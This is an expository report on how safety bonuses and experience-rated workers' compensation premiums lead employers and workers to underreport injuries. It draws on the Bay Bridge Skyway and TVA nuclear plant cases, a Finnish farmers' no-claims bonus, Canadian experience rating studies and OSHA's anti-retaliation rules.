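Twelve of the 15 injuries were in the state's database of compensation claims, so somebody had reported them, even though they were missing from KFM's log. The database would have been hard to check because it listed KFM's injured workers under eight different tax numbers and classified all of them as clerical office employees, although their injury descriptions referred to construction work. The auditor did not establish who had made these errors.

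KFM had an explanation for each unrecorded injury. A doctor told a welder with an injured elbow not to climb or use his right arm for 21 days. KFM argued that he could still do his routine work, so the injury did not have to be recorded, but the welder said he had spent about a week on light duties. Another worker was hit by a grinder and ticked "No" for the injury question on that day's time card. His neck stiffened the next morning. KFM cited the time card as evidence that the injury had not happened at work.

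That card shows how a bonus can affect the log without anyone lying. A worker who feels sore at the end of a shift has a reason to tick "No" when "Yes" might cost the crew money. If the soreness proves serious, the employer has a signed statement that nothing happened.

Company doctors and nurses could also affect what went into the log, since an injury that needs only first aid is not recordable. A former KFM field safety manager said in a written statement that on-site nurses sometimes recorded treatment beyond first aid as first aid. A welder told Cal/OSHA that safety managers sat in on his medical appointments and bargained with the doctor over the wording of his work restrictions. These are workers' allegations from an investigation file, and KFM disputed the agency's conclusions.

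In June 2006 Cal/OSHA cited KFM for failing to record 13 injuries properly, 11 of them from 2004. One injured worker had lost consciousness after a blow to the head. The fine was $5,790, including $5,000 for a willful violation, which Confined Space reports was the maximum. A Kiewit spokesman said the issues involved "recordkeeping and paperwork processes only" and in no way diminished the project's safety achievements. KFM appealed, arguing that the 13 cases were either fraudulent or exempt from the rules. Federal enforcement data from March 2024, reproduced in Good Jobs First's *Violation Tracker Individual Record*, still list the penalty as $5,790, so the appeal does not seem to have reduced it.

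### How safe was the Skyway?

The missing injuries explain only part of KFM's low rate. Adding all 15 to the log would raise the count from 23 to 38. If 23 injuries correspond to 25 percent of the rate on the comparison projects, 38 correspond to 25 × 38/23, or about 41 percent. Cal/OSHA's figures for 2004 give a similar result. KFM had logged eight injuries that year, and the agency added 11, which raised the rate from 1.47 to 3.48, or 40 percent of 8.67.

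KFM would have had to log about 92 injuries to match the other projects, 69 more than it did. The auditor may well have missed some injuries. Only a quarter of the 565 workers it surveyed replied, and an injury that a worker had treated privately or not at all would not have appeared in the claims database. Fifty-two of the workers who replied had been injured, compared with 23 injuries logged for the entire workforce, but many of their injuries were probably too minor to record, and people who have been hurt are more likely to answer a survey about safety.

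The Skyway may also have been safer than the other projects. Cal/OSHA pointed out that nobody had died there, while the four comparison projects had three fatal accidents involving workers. California employers must notify the agency directly of very serious injuries, such as those requiring more than a day in the hospital, and these are hard to conceal. The four projects had 13 serious accidents. Their workers worked about 4.7 million hours in the years for which the auditor had figures, and at that rate the Skyway's 1.9 million hours through 2004 would have produced about five. KFM had reported three by January 2006, one of which it did not need to report.

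If serious accidents were down by roughly half and recorded injuries by three quarters, the site was probably somewhat safer, and its injury log was probably incomplete. But the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, and the periods do not match exactly. Two of the four projects were also retrofits of old bridges, and retrofitting may be more dangerous than building a new bridge.

The records of KFM's partners make the comparison harder to interpret. A Kiewit company building one of the four bridges, the Benicia-Martinez, recorded between 0.5 and 1.7 injuries per 100 workers in each of the three years, even fewer than KFM recorded on the Skyway. FCI helped build another, the Carquinez, where the rate was about 15. Kiewit may have run safer sites than its competitors, or it may have used the same criteria on both bridges to decide which injuries were recordable, and the published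 rates are consistent with either explanation.

Cal/OSHA's investigation of KFM took an inspector over 400 hours, according to a February 2008 follow-up by the California State Auditor, so the fine came to less than $15 per hour of the inspector's time. The auditor had recommended that the agency look for employers with suspiciously low injury rates, compare their logs with compensation claims and survey workers confidentially. Cal/OSHA answered that this was impractical without an electronic system for collecting the logs, of which California employers might produce a million a year. By April 2007 it had not acted on the recommendation.

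The $5,790 fine gave KFM very little reason to keep a better log. Experts told the Tribune that a rate as low as KFM's could save it up to $7 million a year in insurance premiums. The saving may have been smaller, because the estimate assumed a common type of policy and Confined Space later described KFM as self-insured. But a company that was certain to be caught would still profit from an inaccurate log if it gained more than the fine and could keep the gain.

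### False injury rates at nuclear plants

From September 2002, Stone & Webster Construction, a subsidiary of the Shaw Group, did maintenance and other work for the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal body that generates electricity. It worked at TVA's three nuclear plants: Browns Ferry in Alabama, and Sequoyah and Watts Bar in Tennessee. The contract paid the company bonuses if its recordable and lost-time injuries stayed below certain levels, according to Alarcón's (2014) federal appeals court ruling in *United States v. Cardin*.

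In March 2003 Stone & Webster hired Walter Cardin as a medical case manager. He treated injured employees, documented their injuries and recommended whether to classify each one as recordable, at first for Browns Ferry and later for all three plants. The company could lose a bonus if too many injuries were classified as recordable.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (2013), Cardin produced false injury rates for all three plants in 2004 and 2005, and for Browns Ferry and Sequoyah in 2006. The company used these rates to collect more than $2.5 million in safety bonuses. Prosecutors presented evidence of more than 80 injuries he had not properly recorded, including broken bones, torn ligaments and hernias, and showed that he had misrepresented the causes and severity of some injuries.

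Even when an X-ray documents a broken bone, the log contains only what the employer writes in it. A researcher who applied the severity test to Stone & Webster's log would have relied on Cardin's judgment of which injuries were severe.

Some employees testified that Cardin's false records had delayed their medical treatment or kept them from getting proper treatment. The US attorney whose office prosecuted him said that employees had become more reluctant to report injuries, that safety problems had gone unaddressed, and that people had kept working with medical conditions that put them and others at risk. He was presenting the prosecution's view, and the Justice Department's account of the trial gives no figures for these effects.

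A jury convicted Cardin of eight counts of major fraud against the United States in November 2012. He had testified that he handled only the first of three stages, that he followed the company's protocol, and that his superiors were responsible for the errors. He also denied knowing that the bonuses depended on his classifications, but investigators had found documents in his desk drawers linking the two. The judge decided that he had lied on the stand and sentenced him to 78 months in prison.

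In August 2014 the appeals court upheld Cardin's conviction and sentence. By then he conceded that all or nearly all of the injuries had been recordable, but he still called his classifications mistakes. He also argued that his lawyer, whose fees Shaw had agreed to pay, could not freely blame the company. The court noted that he had chosen to keep that lawyer after the trial judge warned him about the conflict, and that he had blamed his superiors in his testimony.

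Stone & Webster settled with the government without admitting wrongdoing. A spokeswoman said the company had cooperated fully and taken corrective action once it realized the records were wrong, according to ENR's *Shaw Group To Pay $6 Million For Unit's Improper Records*. The settlement placed the company under two years of monitoring by TVA's inspector general, the first such arrangement TVA had made with a contractor.

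### What double repayment deters

The better figure for the repayment is $6.2 million, the specific settlement sum reported by both ENR and World Nuclear News' *Jail sentence for falsification*. The Justice Department says that the company paid back twice the bonuses, which would be $5 million if the bonuses were exactly $2.5 million. The two accounts may not conflict, because prosecutors put the bonuses at "over" $2.5 million for 2004 to 2006, while the settlement also covered 2003. If the bonuses for the whole period came to $3.1 million, the repayment was exactly double.

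At double repayment, k in the hiding condition is 2, so hiding is profitable if the chance of discovery is below 50 percent. A company with $2.5 million in bonuses and a 20 percent chance of discovery can expect to gain 2.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.2), or $1.5 million. If the $6.2 million is compared with bonuses of only $2.5 million, k is about 2.5 and the threshold falls to about 40 percent.

Delay makes repayment cheaper. Stone & Webster collected its bonuses in the mid-2000s and settled in December 2008. At 5 percent interest, $6.2 million due in four years costs a company about $5.1 million today, which brings the break-even chance of discovery back up to 49 percent.

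The proposed fines for bad recordkeeping were small compared with the bonuses. Reliable Plant's *OSHA fines maintenance company at TVA plants $191K* reports that OSHA cited Stone & Webster for 84 unrecorded injuries and proposed penalties of $191,700. That is about $2,300 per injury, while the bonuses came to roughly $30,000 per unrecorded injury.

The formula also treats the company as a single person. Cardin went to prison, but his employer received the bonuses, and he told the appeals court that he had received no direct financial benefit. A company deciding whether to tolerate a false log may care mostly about the repayment, while the employee who fills it in has to weigh prison, his job and what his boss expects. Shaw dismissed Cardin in February 2009, soon after the settlement. Prosecuting more people like him might make it harder to find employees willing to falsify logs, which a larger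 repayment would not do directly.

The more injuries a company hides, the more likely it is to be caught, partly because every hidden injury has at least one witness, the person who was hurt. Suppose each injury has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing the whole scheme. A company that hides 20 injuries then has an 18 percent chance of being caught (1 − 0.99^20), and one that hides 80 has a 55 percent chance (1 − 0.99^80). If a company that is caught must repay double its bonus, hiding 20 injuries is profitable on average, but hiding 80 is not. The 1 percent is invented, but a company that hides only the few injuries that would lose it a bonus is much less likely to be caught than one that hides them routinely.

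### How the cases came to light

| | Skyway | TVA plants |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid the bonuses | KFM | TVA |
| Who received them | Crews, foremen and managers | Stone & Webster |
| Who kept the count | KFM | Stone & Webster, with Cardin recommending classifications |
| Who exposed the problem | Welders who spoke to the Oakland Tribune, followed by the State Auditor | TVA officials who noticed discrepancies in the log |
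| First disputed records | August 2003 or earlier | 2003 |
| Regulator's citation | June 2006 | 2007 |
| Later outcome | Appeal by KFM | Settlement in December 2008, conviction in November 2012 |
| Money the contractor had to pay | $5,790 | $6.2 million, plus OSHA penalties |

TVA had a financial reason to check the injury log carefully, because it paid more when the log listed fewer injuries. Reliable Plant reports that TVA officials contacted OSHA themselves. KFM, which both paid the bonuses on the Skyway and kept the log, had a financial reason not to look for injuries its crews had hidden. A low injury rate could help it with insurers and future clients, so finding those injuries would have cost it more than it saved in bonuses. A customer who pays for a clean record might at least discover hidden injuries independently, though TVA paid the bonuses for some years before its officials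 stopped them.

The unrecorded injuries on the Skyway came to light through people who had less to lose by talking. Many of the welders who came forward had already left or been laid off, and some had compensation claims and lawyers. Workers who still had jobs there often asked the Tribune not to print their names. Even with their help, Cal/OSHA issued its citations only after a newspaper investigation and a state audit, about 14 months after the first article.

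The legal consequences differed far more than the conduct did. Cal/OSHA treated KFM's log as a breach of recordkeeping rules, which carried a small maximum fine. Stone & Webster had used its injury rates to claim federal money, so prosecutors could treat false entries as fraud. They also had far more resources than Cal/OSHA. TVA's inspector general spent six years on the investigation, reviewed more than 500,000 documents and interviewed hundreds of witnesses.

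Exposed cases cannot show how common concealment is. These two would imply about two hidden cases if half of all cases come to light, but about a hundred if only one in fifty does. Exposed cases are probably also unusual. KFM's rate was so far below that of similar projects that a reporter could notice it, whereas a contractor that left out one injury in five would have looked ordinary. Employers whose bonuses led to no concealment would not have attracted an investigation either, so these two cases do not show what share of bonus schemes lead to concealment.

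## A no-claims bonus for Finnish farmers

In July 1997 Mela, the insurance institution for Finnish farmers, introduced a no-claims bonus. Farmers got 10 percent off their accident insurance premium for each year without a claim, up to 50 percent after five years. Each claim that Mela paid reduced the discount by 10 percentage points, but nobody paid more than the full premium.

Self-employed farmers have no foreman to fear and no coworkers who would lose a bonus if a farmer reported an injury, so the Finnish scheme comes closer than the American cases to showing how money alone affects reporting. It also covered nearly the whole occupation, because the insurance was compulsory for anyone farming at least five hectares. About 137,000 people had the insurance in 1996, and they had 10,092 injuries that year, roughly one for every 14 people (Rautiainen, 2002, *Injuries and Occupational Diseases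 in Agriculture in Finland*).

A farmer who did not report an injury gave up compensation from Mela. Mela paid medical costs in full and, if the injury stopped the farmer working for at least three days, 1/360 of the farmer's annual income for each day lost.

### What happened to claims

Rautiainen, Ledolter and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Premium Discount on Workers' Compensation Claims in Agriculture in Finland*, analyzed 132,134 injury claims from January 1990 to December 2003. They sorted the claims into seven classes by the length of disability a doctor had determined, and calculated a monthly rate for each class. They left out occupational diseases and back injuries, including sore backs, which are among the easiest injuries to keep quiet about.

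The study used an interrupted time series analysis, which tests for a jump in a series of figures at the date when a policy began. Minor injuries rise every summer and one bad month tends to follow another, so comparing the averages before and after July 1997 would have been misleading. The model estimates how closely each month's rate follows the preceding months and the same season a year earlier, and how far the level shifted when the bonus began. It also allows for shifts when a new sickness insurance policy began in 1991, the minimum farm size changed in 1994 and Finland joined the European Union in 1995. But no comparable group of farmers stayed outside the scheme, so the model cannot separate the effect of the bonus from that of any other change in mid-1997.

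The table gives the results. The last column shows approximate 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published t-ratios (each estimate divided by its standard error). For absences of 30 to 89 days, the rounded t-ratio is too close to zero to give a usable interval.

| Days of disability | Claims, 1990–2003 | Average monthly claims per 10,000 farmers | Estimated change | Approximate 95% interval |
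|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,296 | 5.3 | −16.3% | −26% to −7% |
| 1–6 | 17,043 | 6.3 | −14.1% | −28% to 0% |
| 7–13 | 36,735 | 13.6 | −19.5% | −34% to −5% |
| 14–29 | 32,436 | 12.0 | −8.4% | −18% to +1% |
| 30–89 | 23,542 | 8.8 | +0.1% | – |
| 90–364 | 6,738 | 2.6 | −11.7% | −31% to +8% |
| 365 or more | 1,344 | 0.5 | +17.9% | −14% to +50% |
| All claims | 132,134 | 49.1 | −10.2% | −21% to +1% |

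Rautiainen and colleagues reported significant falls in total claims and in each class of claims for absences of up to 29 days, but no significant change in claims for longer absences. The falls in total claims and in the 14–29 day class are significant at the usual 5 percent level only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that the bonus increased claims. Adding up the estimates for the separate classes gives a fall of about 15 percent in claims for absences under 30 days and about 2 percent in claims for longer ones.

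### One farmer's choice

The average premium in 1996 was about 75 euros a year, or 0.79 percent of income, which implies an income of about 9,500 euros. If a farmer with that premium and income claims for an injury in the first year of the scheme, the discount is delayed by a year, and the farmer pays an extra 7.50 euros in each of the next five years, or 37.50 euros in all. For a cut that needs 25 euros of treatment and no time off, the farmer loses 12.50 euros by claiming. If the injury means ten days off work, the claim pays about 264 euros plus medical costs, so the farmer would lose more than 225 euros by not claiming.

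Premiums rose in later years, and Rautiainen and colleagues put the break-even point at 50 to 100 euros for most farmers over the study period. They concluded that farmers had no financial reason to avoid filing a claim, even for a three-day absence.

The cost of a claim depended on the discount the farmer already had. Under the scheme's rules, a farmer with a 10 percent discount who made a claim dropped to zero instead of rising to 20 percent. With no further claims, that farmer would pay an extra 90 percent of one annual premium before catching up. By 2004 the average premium was 217 euros, so the claim would have cost about 195 euros. The insurance paid only about 112 euros for three days off but about 260 euros for seven, so even this farmer would have done better to claim for a week's absence.

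A farmer at the maximum discount had much less to lose by making a claim. One claim reduced the discount from 50 to 40 percent, and another claim-free year restored it, so the claim cost only a tenth of one year's full premium. About 93 percent of farmers made no claim in the first year. If the same share avoided claims each year, independently of earlier years, about 70 percent had reached the maximum by July 2002. If farmers had been weighing the bonus against the compensation, some of the missing minor claims should have returned around then. Rautiainen and colleagues estimated a single lasting shift in claims, which would not reveal such a recovery.

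### Fewer injuries or fewer claims?

The strongest sign of suppression is that the claim rate did not change for injuries that kept farmers off work for 30 to 89 days, a class with more than 23,000 claims. If farmers had become careful enough to prevent a fifth of the injuries that kept them off work for a week or two, they would probably have prevented some of these longer absences too. By the severity test, some of the shorter absences probably still happened but went unclaimed.

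The timing also fits suppression. Researchers later re-analyzed the data to separate immediate from gradual change and found that the fall was immediate, according to a review abstract in *Intervention Effectiveness in Finnish Agriculture* (2008). But farmers could also have started taking more care at once, so the timing is weaker evidence than the lack of a fall in long absences.

In other research on the same insurance, Rautiainen and colleagues found that farmers who belonged to an occupational health service filed more minor claims than other farmers but no more serious ones. They suspected that members were more likely to report the small injuries they had. If so, the number of minor claims in Finland could rise or fall considerably without any change in how dangerous the farms were.

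The main evidence that the bonus prevented injuries is the drop in claims for absences of 7 to 13 days, which made up about half of the overall fall. A farmer who hid such an injury would have lost far more money than the bonus was worth. Claims for 7 to 13 days fell by 20 percent, and claims without lost time fell by 16 percent. If the bonus had only discouraged claims, those without lost time should have fallen the most, because they were worth the least. Rautiainen and colleagues therefore concluded that the bonus had probably prevented some injuries as well as discouraging claims.

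The gap between 16 and 20 percent is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so it is weak evidence of which class fell more. Farmers may also have stopped claiming for the most trivial injuries long before the bonus. In a 1986 survey that Rautiainen and colleagues cite, about 81 percent of farmers' unclaimed injuries had caused no disability. The claims without lost time that remained in the 1990s may mostly have been for injuries with medical bills large enough to be worth claiming.

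Some farmers may have misjudged the bonus's value. Rautiainen and colleagues point out that Finns were familiar with a similar but more valuable discount on car insurance, and that farmers may have hoped a good record would help them negotiate other policies. A farmer who overestimated the bonus could have lost money by hiding a week-long injury. This is also a problem for the formula in the first section, because people act on what they think they will lose by reporting.

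The estimate for absences of 90 to 364 days also complicates the case for suppression. The estimated fall is nearly 12 percent, larger than for absences of 14 to 29 days, but this class has too few claims to rule out no change. If the fall was real, the bonus may have prevented some serious injuries. Suppression probably explains part of the fall in minor claims, but the study can't show how much because it had no record of injuries other than the claims.

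The 2008 review abstract omits this uncertainty. It describes the fall in claims as a fall in injuries and suggests, based on this one study, that financial incentives may reduce farm injuries better than education does.

### Ontario's rebates

Most insurance against work injuries covers employees, and their employers pay for it. Under experience rating, an employer's premium rises with the cost of its own workers' claims, so the employer gains when an injury goes unclaimed, while the injured worker loses the compensation. A Finnish farmer both paid the premium and received the compensation, and so had a reason to claim for any serious injury.

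Ontario has some of the best evidence on how employers respond. Its public insurer, the Workplace Safety and Insurance Board (WSIB), introduced a rebate program called NEER in 1984. Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of the experience-rating program in Ontario, Canada*, give the formula:

rebate or surcharge = rating factor × (actual claim costs − expected claim costs)

If the result is negative, the employer receives a rebate. Expected costs are the average for similar employers, adjusted for payroll. The rating factor is the share of the difference between actual and expected costs that the employer bears. It was higher for employers with larger premiums and ranged from 25 to 100 percent between 1998 and 2007.

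Suppose an employer has expected costs of $100,000, actual costs of $70,000 and a rating factor of 60 percent, so it receives a rebate of $18,000. If another worker gets hurt and the claim costs $10,000, the rebate shrinks by $6,000. If the worker instead comes in the next day to sit at a desk, and the claim costs only $1,000 in medical bills, the rebate shrinks by $600. The employer can therefore save $5,400 without preventing the injury or hiding it completely.

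Claims in Ontario followed this pattern. Tompa and colleagues compared employers with different rating factors, allowing for industry, growth and unemployment. A rating factor 10 percent higher was associated with:

| Outcome, relative to the size of the workforce | Difference |
|---|---|
| All claims | No significant difference |
| Claims with lost time | 1.4% fewer |
| Claims without lost time | 0.4% more |
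| Days on benefits | 3.7% fewer |
| Permanent impairments | No significant difference |
| Permanent impairments without lost time | 3.4% more |
| Denied claims | 4.4% more |

Permanent impairments are among the hardest injuries to hide, and employers with more at stake had no fewer of them. But these employers had more workers with a permanent impairment and no recorded time off. Some of those workers may have been able to keep working in a suitable job, but others may have returned before they were ready or taken time off that nobody recorded.

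Tompa gave a more favorable interpretation in Canadian HR Reporter's *Is experience rating hurting prevention efforts?* He thought experience rating mainly encouraged employers to limit the effects of an injury after it happened, which can include finding suitable work for the injured person. That may be good for both the employer and the worker, but it does not make the workplace safer.

Better evidence for prevention comes from Ontario, which substantially increased the degree of experience rating for all firms in the program in 2004. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (Tompa et al., 2013) studied 21,558 firms and found that claims then fell on all seven measures, including permanent impairments. However, these declines followed long-term trends, so the change may not have caused them.

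After British Columbia began extending experience rating to most employers in 1986, claims for medical care only and claims for short absences each fell by about 8 percent. Claims for permanent disability rose by about a third, and deaths showed no clear change. The premium formula counted only costs from roughly the first two and a half years after an injury, so employers avoided part of the cost of disabilities that took longer to assess.

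The two provinces also differ in how quickly they reward a good record. Ontario settled accounts at the end of each year, while British Columbia adjusts premiums gradually based on past claims. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C.* (2016) describes a comparison by Tompa's team of about 13,000 Ontario firms with 6,600 in British Columbia. Claims fell further and faster in Ontario, but the reductions lasted longer in British Columbia. Tompa thought a slower reward might reduce the temptation to manage claims aggressively for one year. It might also discourage employers from making expensive safety improvements, because they would wait longer to recover the cost.

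Research on other kinds of safety program gives little reason to expect financial rewards to prevent many accidents. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, by Dyreborg and colleagues, assessed 120 programs from 100 studies published by mid-2015. Its results disagreed with those of earlier reviews, which had found economic incentives effective. Engineering changes worked best, especially those that protect workers without anyone having to decide to use them.

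### Inquiries into suppressed claims

In 2010 the WSIB asked Harry Arthurs, a professor, to review its finances. His report, *Funding Fairness* (2012), describes experience rating as the most contentious subject of the inquiry. At public hearings he heard roughly 50 accounts of employers who had threatened injured workers, paid them not to claim, or told them to say the accident had happened elsewhere. Only one account was independently confirmed. In that case the employer admitted making false statements to the WSIB, which canceled the employer's rebate and imposed a surcharge.

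Arthurs tried to find out how common this was but learned little from the enforcement records. The WSIB investigated 153 employers in 2009 and 2010, and 49 were convicted. It also imposed about 4,500 small penalties in 2010 alone for late, missing or inaccurate reports, many of which may have been innocent mistakes. Because it did not audit employers for suppressed claims, the low number of convictions did not show that suppression was rare.

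Arthurs concluded that the WSIB faced "something of a moral crisis" because it was paying rebates that almost certainly led some employers to suppress claims, and was doing too little to stop them. In the 15 years before 2010, it paid $2.5 billion more in rebates than it collected in surcharges. Arthurs recommended keeping experience rating only if the WSIB could show that the program reduced injuries or helped people return to work, actively looked for abuse, and credibly monitored both.

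The WSIB then commissioned a review of its claim files, summarized in the Institute for Work & Health's *Suppression of workplace injury and illness claims*. Reviewers examined 2,707 claims for injuries that were likely to require time off but that employers had filed as involving no lost time. In 46 of them, the worker had been admitted to a hospital, which doesn't prove that anyone suppressed a claim but is hard to reconcile with missing no work.

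A later study in British Columbia links suppression directly to clean-record rewards. Institute for Work & Health (2021) describes a survey of 699 people who had suffered a work injury or illness in the previous three years. Between 3.7 and 13 percent had experienced claim suppression, depending on the definition, and the researchers thought the lower end more likely. Of the employers whose workers reported claim suppression, 41 percent ran a bonus scheme for accident-free work, compared with 6 percent of the others.

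If 13 percent of the workers had such an employer, those figures imply that about half of the injured workers at firms with bonus schemes experienced suppression, compared with about 9 percent elsewhere. This association is much stronger than the one in the surveys of carpenters, but it has the same weakness, since employers who pressure injured workers may also favor such bonuses. Other reasons for not claiming were also more common. Among workers who had lost at least two days and not applied for benefits, 40 percent did not know they were entitled to them or how to apply, while 3 percent said coworkers had feared losing a bonus.

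Ontario made claim suppression an offense in 2015. Doctors and other health professionals there send their own injury reports to the Workplace Safety and Insurance Board (WSIB), which provides an independent way to discover injuries that the Finnish study lacked. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Concerns about claim suppression in Ontario* reports that about 15 percent of the 1.3 million reports from 2019 to 2023 did not match any claim. The WSIB attributes the unmatched reports mainly to minor injuries, workplaces it does not insure and workers who choose not to claim, and it contacts the workers involved.

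Chris Grawey, a community legal worker, told Canadian Occupational Safety that the WSIB carries out about 300 audits a year among its 330,000 registered employers. If the WSIB chose employers at random and had no other way of discovering hidden claims, it would have to charge an employer caught hiding a claim about 1,100 times what the employer had saved to remove the gain from hiding it. In practice, the WSIB concentrates on employers it considers high-risk, and Grawey said more than half of the audits uncover new claims.

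## OSHA's rules on safety incentives

OSHA itself rewards employers for clean injury logs. The agency oversees about 8.7 million worksites and uses employers' own injury figures to help choose which ones to inspect. GAO warned in 2012 that if those figures were inaccurate, employers doing hazardous work could avoid inspections or even qualify for exemption from routine ones. An employer that pays workers for having no reported injuries may therefore also get fewer inspections, whether or not it intended to.

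Congress never told OSHA to regulate safety bonuses, so the agency has relied on its recordkeeping rules and on a general ban on retaliation. Between 2011 and 2018, it first discouraged rate-based programs, then treated many of them as unlawful, and finally allowed them with safeguards.

### A ban for volunteers

OSHA first applied its rules on safety incentives to sites in its Voluntary Protection Programs, which it inspected least. In a June memo, OSHA (2011) told its regional offices that an employer did not qualify for the programs if its incentives could discourage workers from reporting. This ruled out paid time off for the unit whose injury rate fell most and a pizza party for an injury-free period. Employers could still give T-shirts to members of safety committees, offer modest rewards for safety suggestions, or throw a party when everyone had finished safety training.

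If an applicant refused to change its incentive program, the regional office would recommend that it withdraw its application. Existing participants had 90 days to comply and might then spend a year on conditional status. They could be removed if they refused to change. Officials in one region told GAO that almost 20 percent of their participants had incentive programs that broke the new policy.

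OSHA judged the bonus by its likely effect, so it did not have to prove that anyone had hidden an injury. This made the policy easier to apply than any of the rules that followed. But the policy covered only employers that had volunteered for the program, and the harshest penalty was removal from it.

### A lost bonus as retaliation

For other employers, OSHA turned to section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which forbids retaliation against workers who exercise their rights under the Act, including the right to report an injury. In *Employer Safety Incentive and Disincentive Policies and Practices* (March 2012), Fairfax, a senior OSHA official, advised that denying a bonus to a worker or a whole crew because the worker reported an injury could be unlawful discrimination.

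An important factor was whether the bonus was large enough that losing it might dissuade a reasonable worker from reporting. Fairfax took this test from *Burlington Northern v. White*, a 2006 Supreme Court case about retaliation over a sex discrimination complaint. An employer could therefore offer a small prize for an injury-free month with little legal risk, but a large prize was riskier, and the memo gave no dollar threshold. Fairfax thought workers were more likely to stay silent when one report would lose the whole crew its reward, and that the risk of unlawful discrimination might increase when managers' bonuses depended on low injury rates.

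The memo was much firmer about punishment than about rewards. Fairfax called disciplining every injured worker regardless of the circumstances a direct violation, while withholding a bonus only "could be" one. The surveys of carpenters support that difference, since they linked low reporting more clearly to discipline than to prizes. EHS Today's *Your Incentive Program Might Be Illegal!* quotes Peg Seminario, safety director of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, who expected the memo to help unions in enforcement cases and in dealing directly with employers.

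Section 11(c) was a weak tool for this purpose because OSHA could act only if a worker complained within 30 days, and few workers would file a federal complaint against their employer over a withheld gift card. GAO added that such a complaint addressed the harm to one worker and might not change the program's effect on other workers. Under the recordkeeping rules, OSHA could cite an employer for leaving an injury out of the log, but not for offering a bonus that gave workers a reason to hide it.

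OSHA began auditing injury logs in 2009. Inspectors asked whether prizes depended on the number of injuries in the log, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. If they found unrecorded injuries and concluded that a bonus had contributed, they could classify the violation as willful, which carried a higher penalty. But OSHA's guidance did not explain how to make that judgment, and GAO found that inspectors were inconsistent. An official in one area office said the penalty would be the same with or without a bonus.

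In April 2012, GAO recommended that OSHA apply the policy on rate-based programs to its other cooperative programs, including one that exempts small employers with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections for up to three years. It also recommended that the manual for inspectors explain how incentives and safety culture can affect reporting. OSHA agreed with both recommendations. GAO did not recommend a ban for all employers, and its review had found little research that could have justified one. OSHA officials said they might be able to write a regulation on incentives but had given priority to serious hazards.

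### The 2016 rule

OSHA wrote a regulation four years later, as part of a plan to collect more injury data. *Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2016) required about 34,000 establishments with 250 or more employees to send in details of their injuries and illnesses, some 713,000 cases a year. Smaller establishments in certain industries were to send annual summaries. OSHA intended to use the data to decide where to inspect, and to publish the data by establishment without identifying individual workers.

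At a public meeting on the proposal in January 2014, many participants warned that it would give employers a new reason to underreport injuries. Some said employers were already punishing workers who reported them. OSHA went ahead with the data collection but added a clause, 29 CFR 1904.35(b)(1)(iv), which forbids employers to discriminate in any manner against an employee for reporting a work injury.

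OSHA said the clause created no new duty, because section 11(c) already banned such retaliation. Some employers said this made the clause unnecessary. OSHA replied that workers may not know how to complain, may not have time to, or may fear more retaliation if they do. The new clause let OSHA cite an employer even if no one had complained. The agency could also require the employer to change its bonus policy and pay the lost bonus to everyone who would have received it.

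OSHA also became stricter about bonuses. The 2012 memo had said that withholding one could be unlawful, but the explanation published with the 2016 rule said that disqualifying a worker from a bonus for reporting an injury was a violation. In guidance that October, *Interpretation of 1904.35(b)(1)(i) and (iv)*, Dougherty (2016) said that OSHA would have to prove that an employee had reported an injury, that the employer had taken an action that would deter a reasonable employee from reporting, and that the employer had acted because of the report.

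Dougherty gave the example of an employer that raffles off a $500 gift card in every month without a lost-time injury. Canceling the raffle simply because someone reported such an injury would likely break OSHA's rule. The employer could instead hold the raffle in months when everyone followed specific safety rules, such as wearing hard hats and fall protection. It could also reward workers for attending training or identifying hazards. If it disciplined an injured worker for breaking a safety rule, it had to give the same discipline to uninjured workers who broke that rule.

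The first of Dougherty's three conditions creates a gap, because OSHA cannot prove retaliation for a report that nobody made. If a bonus deters all workers from reporting injuries, the employer never has to withhold it, and no one suffers retaliation. A bonus that deters only some workers is easier to challenge, because someone eventually reports an injury and loses the money.

OSHA's evidence against bonuses consisted largely of examples. The United Steelworkers union described an employer that held drawings for prizes such as a large-screen television and excluded anyone who had reported a recordable injury. A professional body for occupational physicians said many of its members knew of cases where bonuses for staying injury-free had led to peer pressure against reporting. OSHA also said GAO had found that rate-based programs may discourage reporting and that more positive programs did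 not have the same effect. OSHA overstated the contrast, because the studies GAO reviewed detected no effect on reporting from either type.

OSHA had better evidence about other practices, such as discipline and drug testing. At audited workplaces that disciplined workers for reporting injuries, about half of the workers said the policy deterred reporting. Its evidence on drug testing came partly from Morantz and Mas's study of a retail chain. The rule allowed an employer to test someone who reported an injury only if there was a reasonable possibility that drug use had contributed to it, so testing a worker who reported a bee sting would probably be unlawful.

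Some companies paid workers for keeping their blood lead levels low and asked OSHA not to interfere. OSHA answered that it did not intend to ban all incentive programs. These bonuses are less likely to lead to hidden problems, because employers can measure lead in a blood sample without relying on workers to report anything.

### Challenges in court

Safety+Health's *Dec. 1 enforcement deadline for recordkeeping anti-retaliation provisions remains on track* reports that eight employers' groups, including the National Association of Manufacturers, sued in Texas in July 2016 and asked the court to suspend OSHA's anti-retaliation provisions. They argued that the incentives and drug tests OSHA was restricting were integral to reducing injuries and that businesses would suffer irreparable harm without them.

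The judge refused on November 28 because the groups had not shown that such harm would result, according to FordHarrison's *OSHA Anti-Retaliation Rule Will Take Effect December 1* (2016). He was deciding only whether to block the rule while the case continued, not whether the rule was lawful or whether bonuses prevent injuries. OSHA began enforcing the provisions on December 1.

Law360's *TEXO ABC/AGC Inc et al v. Perez et al* reports that after the change of president in January 2017, the AFL-CIO and the United Steelworkers asked to defend the rule themselves in case the new administration would not. The Texas case ended that June.

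A second lawsuit lasted much longer. The National Association of Home Builders, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others filed it in Oklahoma in January 2017. That July, the government asked to pause the case so that OSHA could reconsider the rule, according to the timeline in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *National Association of Home Builders of the United States, Chamber v. Acosta*. OSHA revised the reporting requirements in January 2019 but kept the ban on retaliation. The business groups then amended their complaint to challenge only the ban, according to Public Citizen's *National Ass'n of Homebuilders v. Acosta*.

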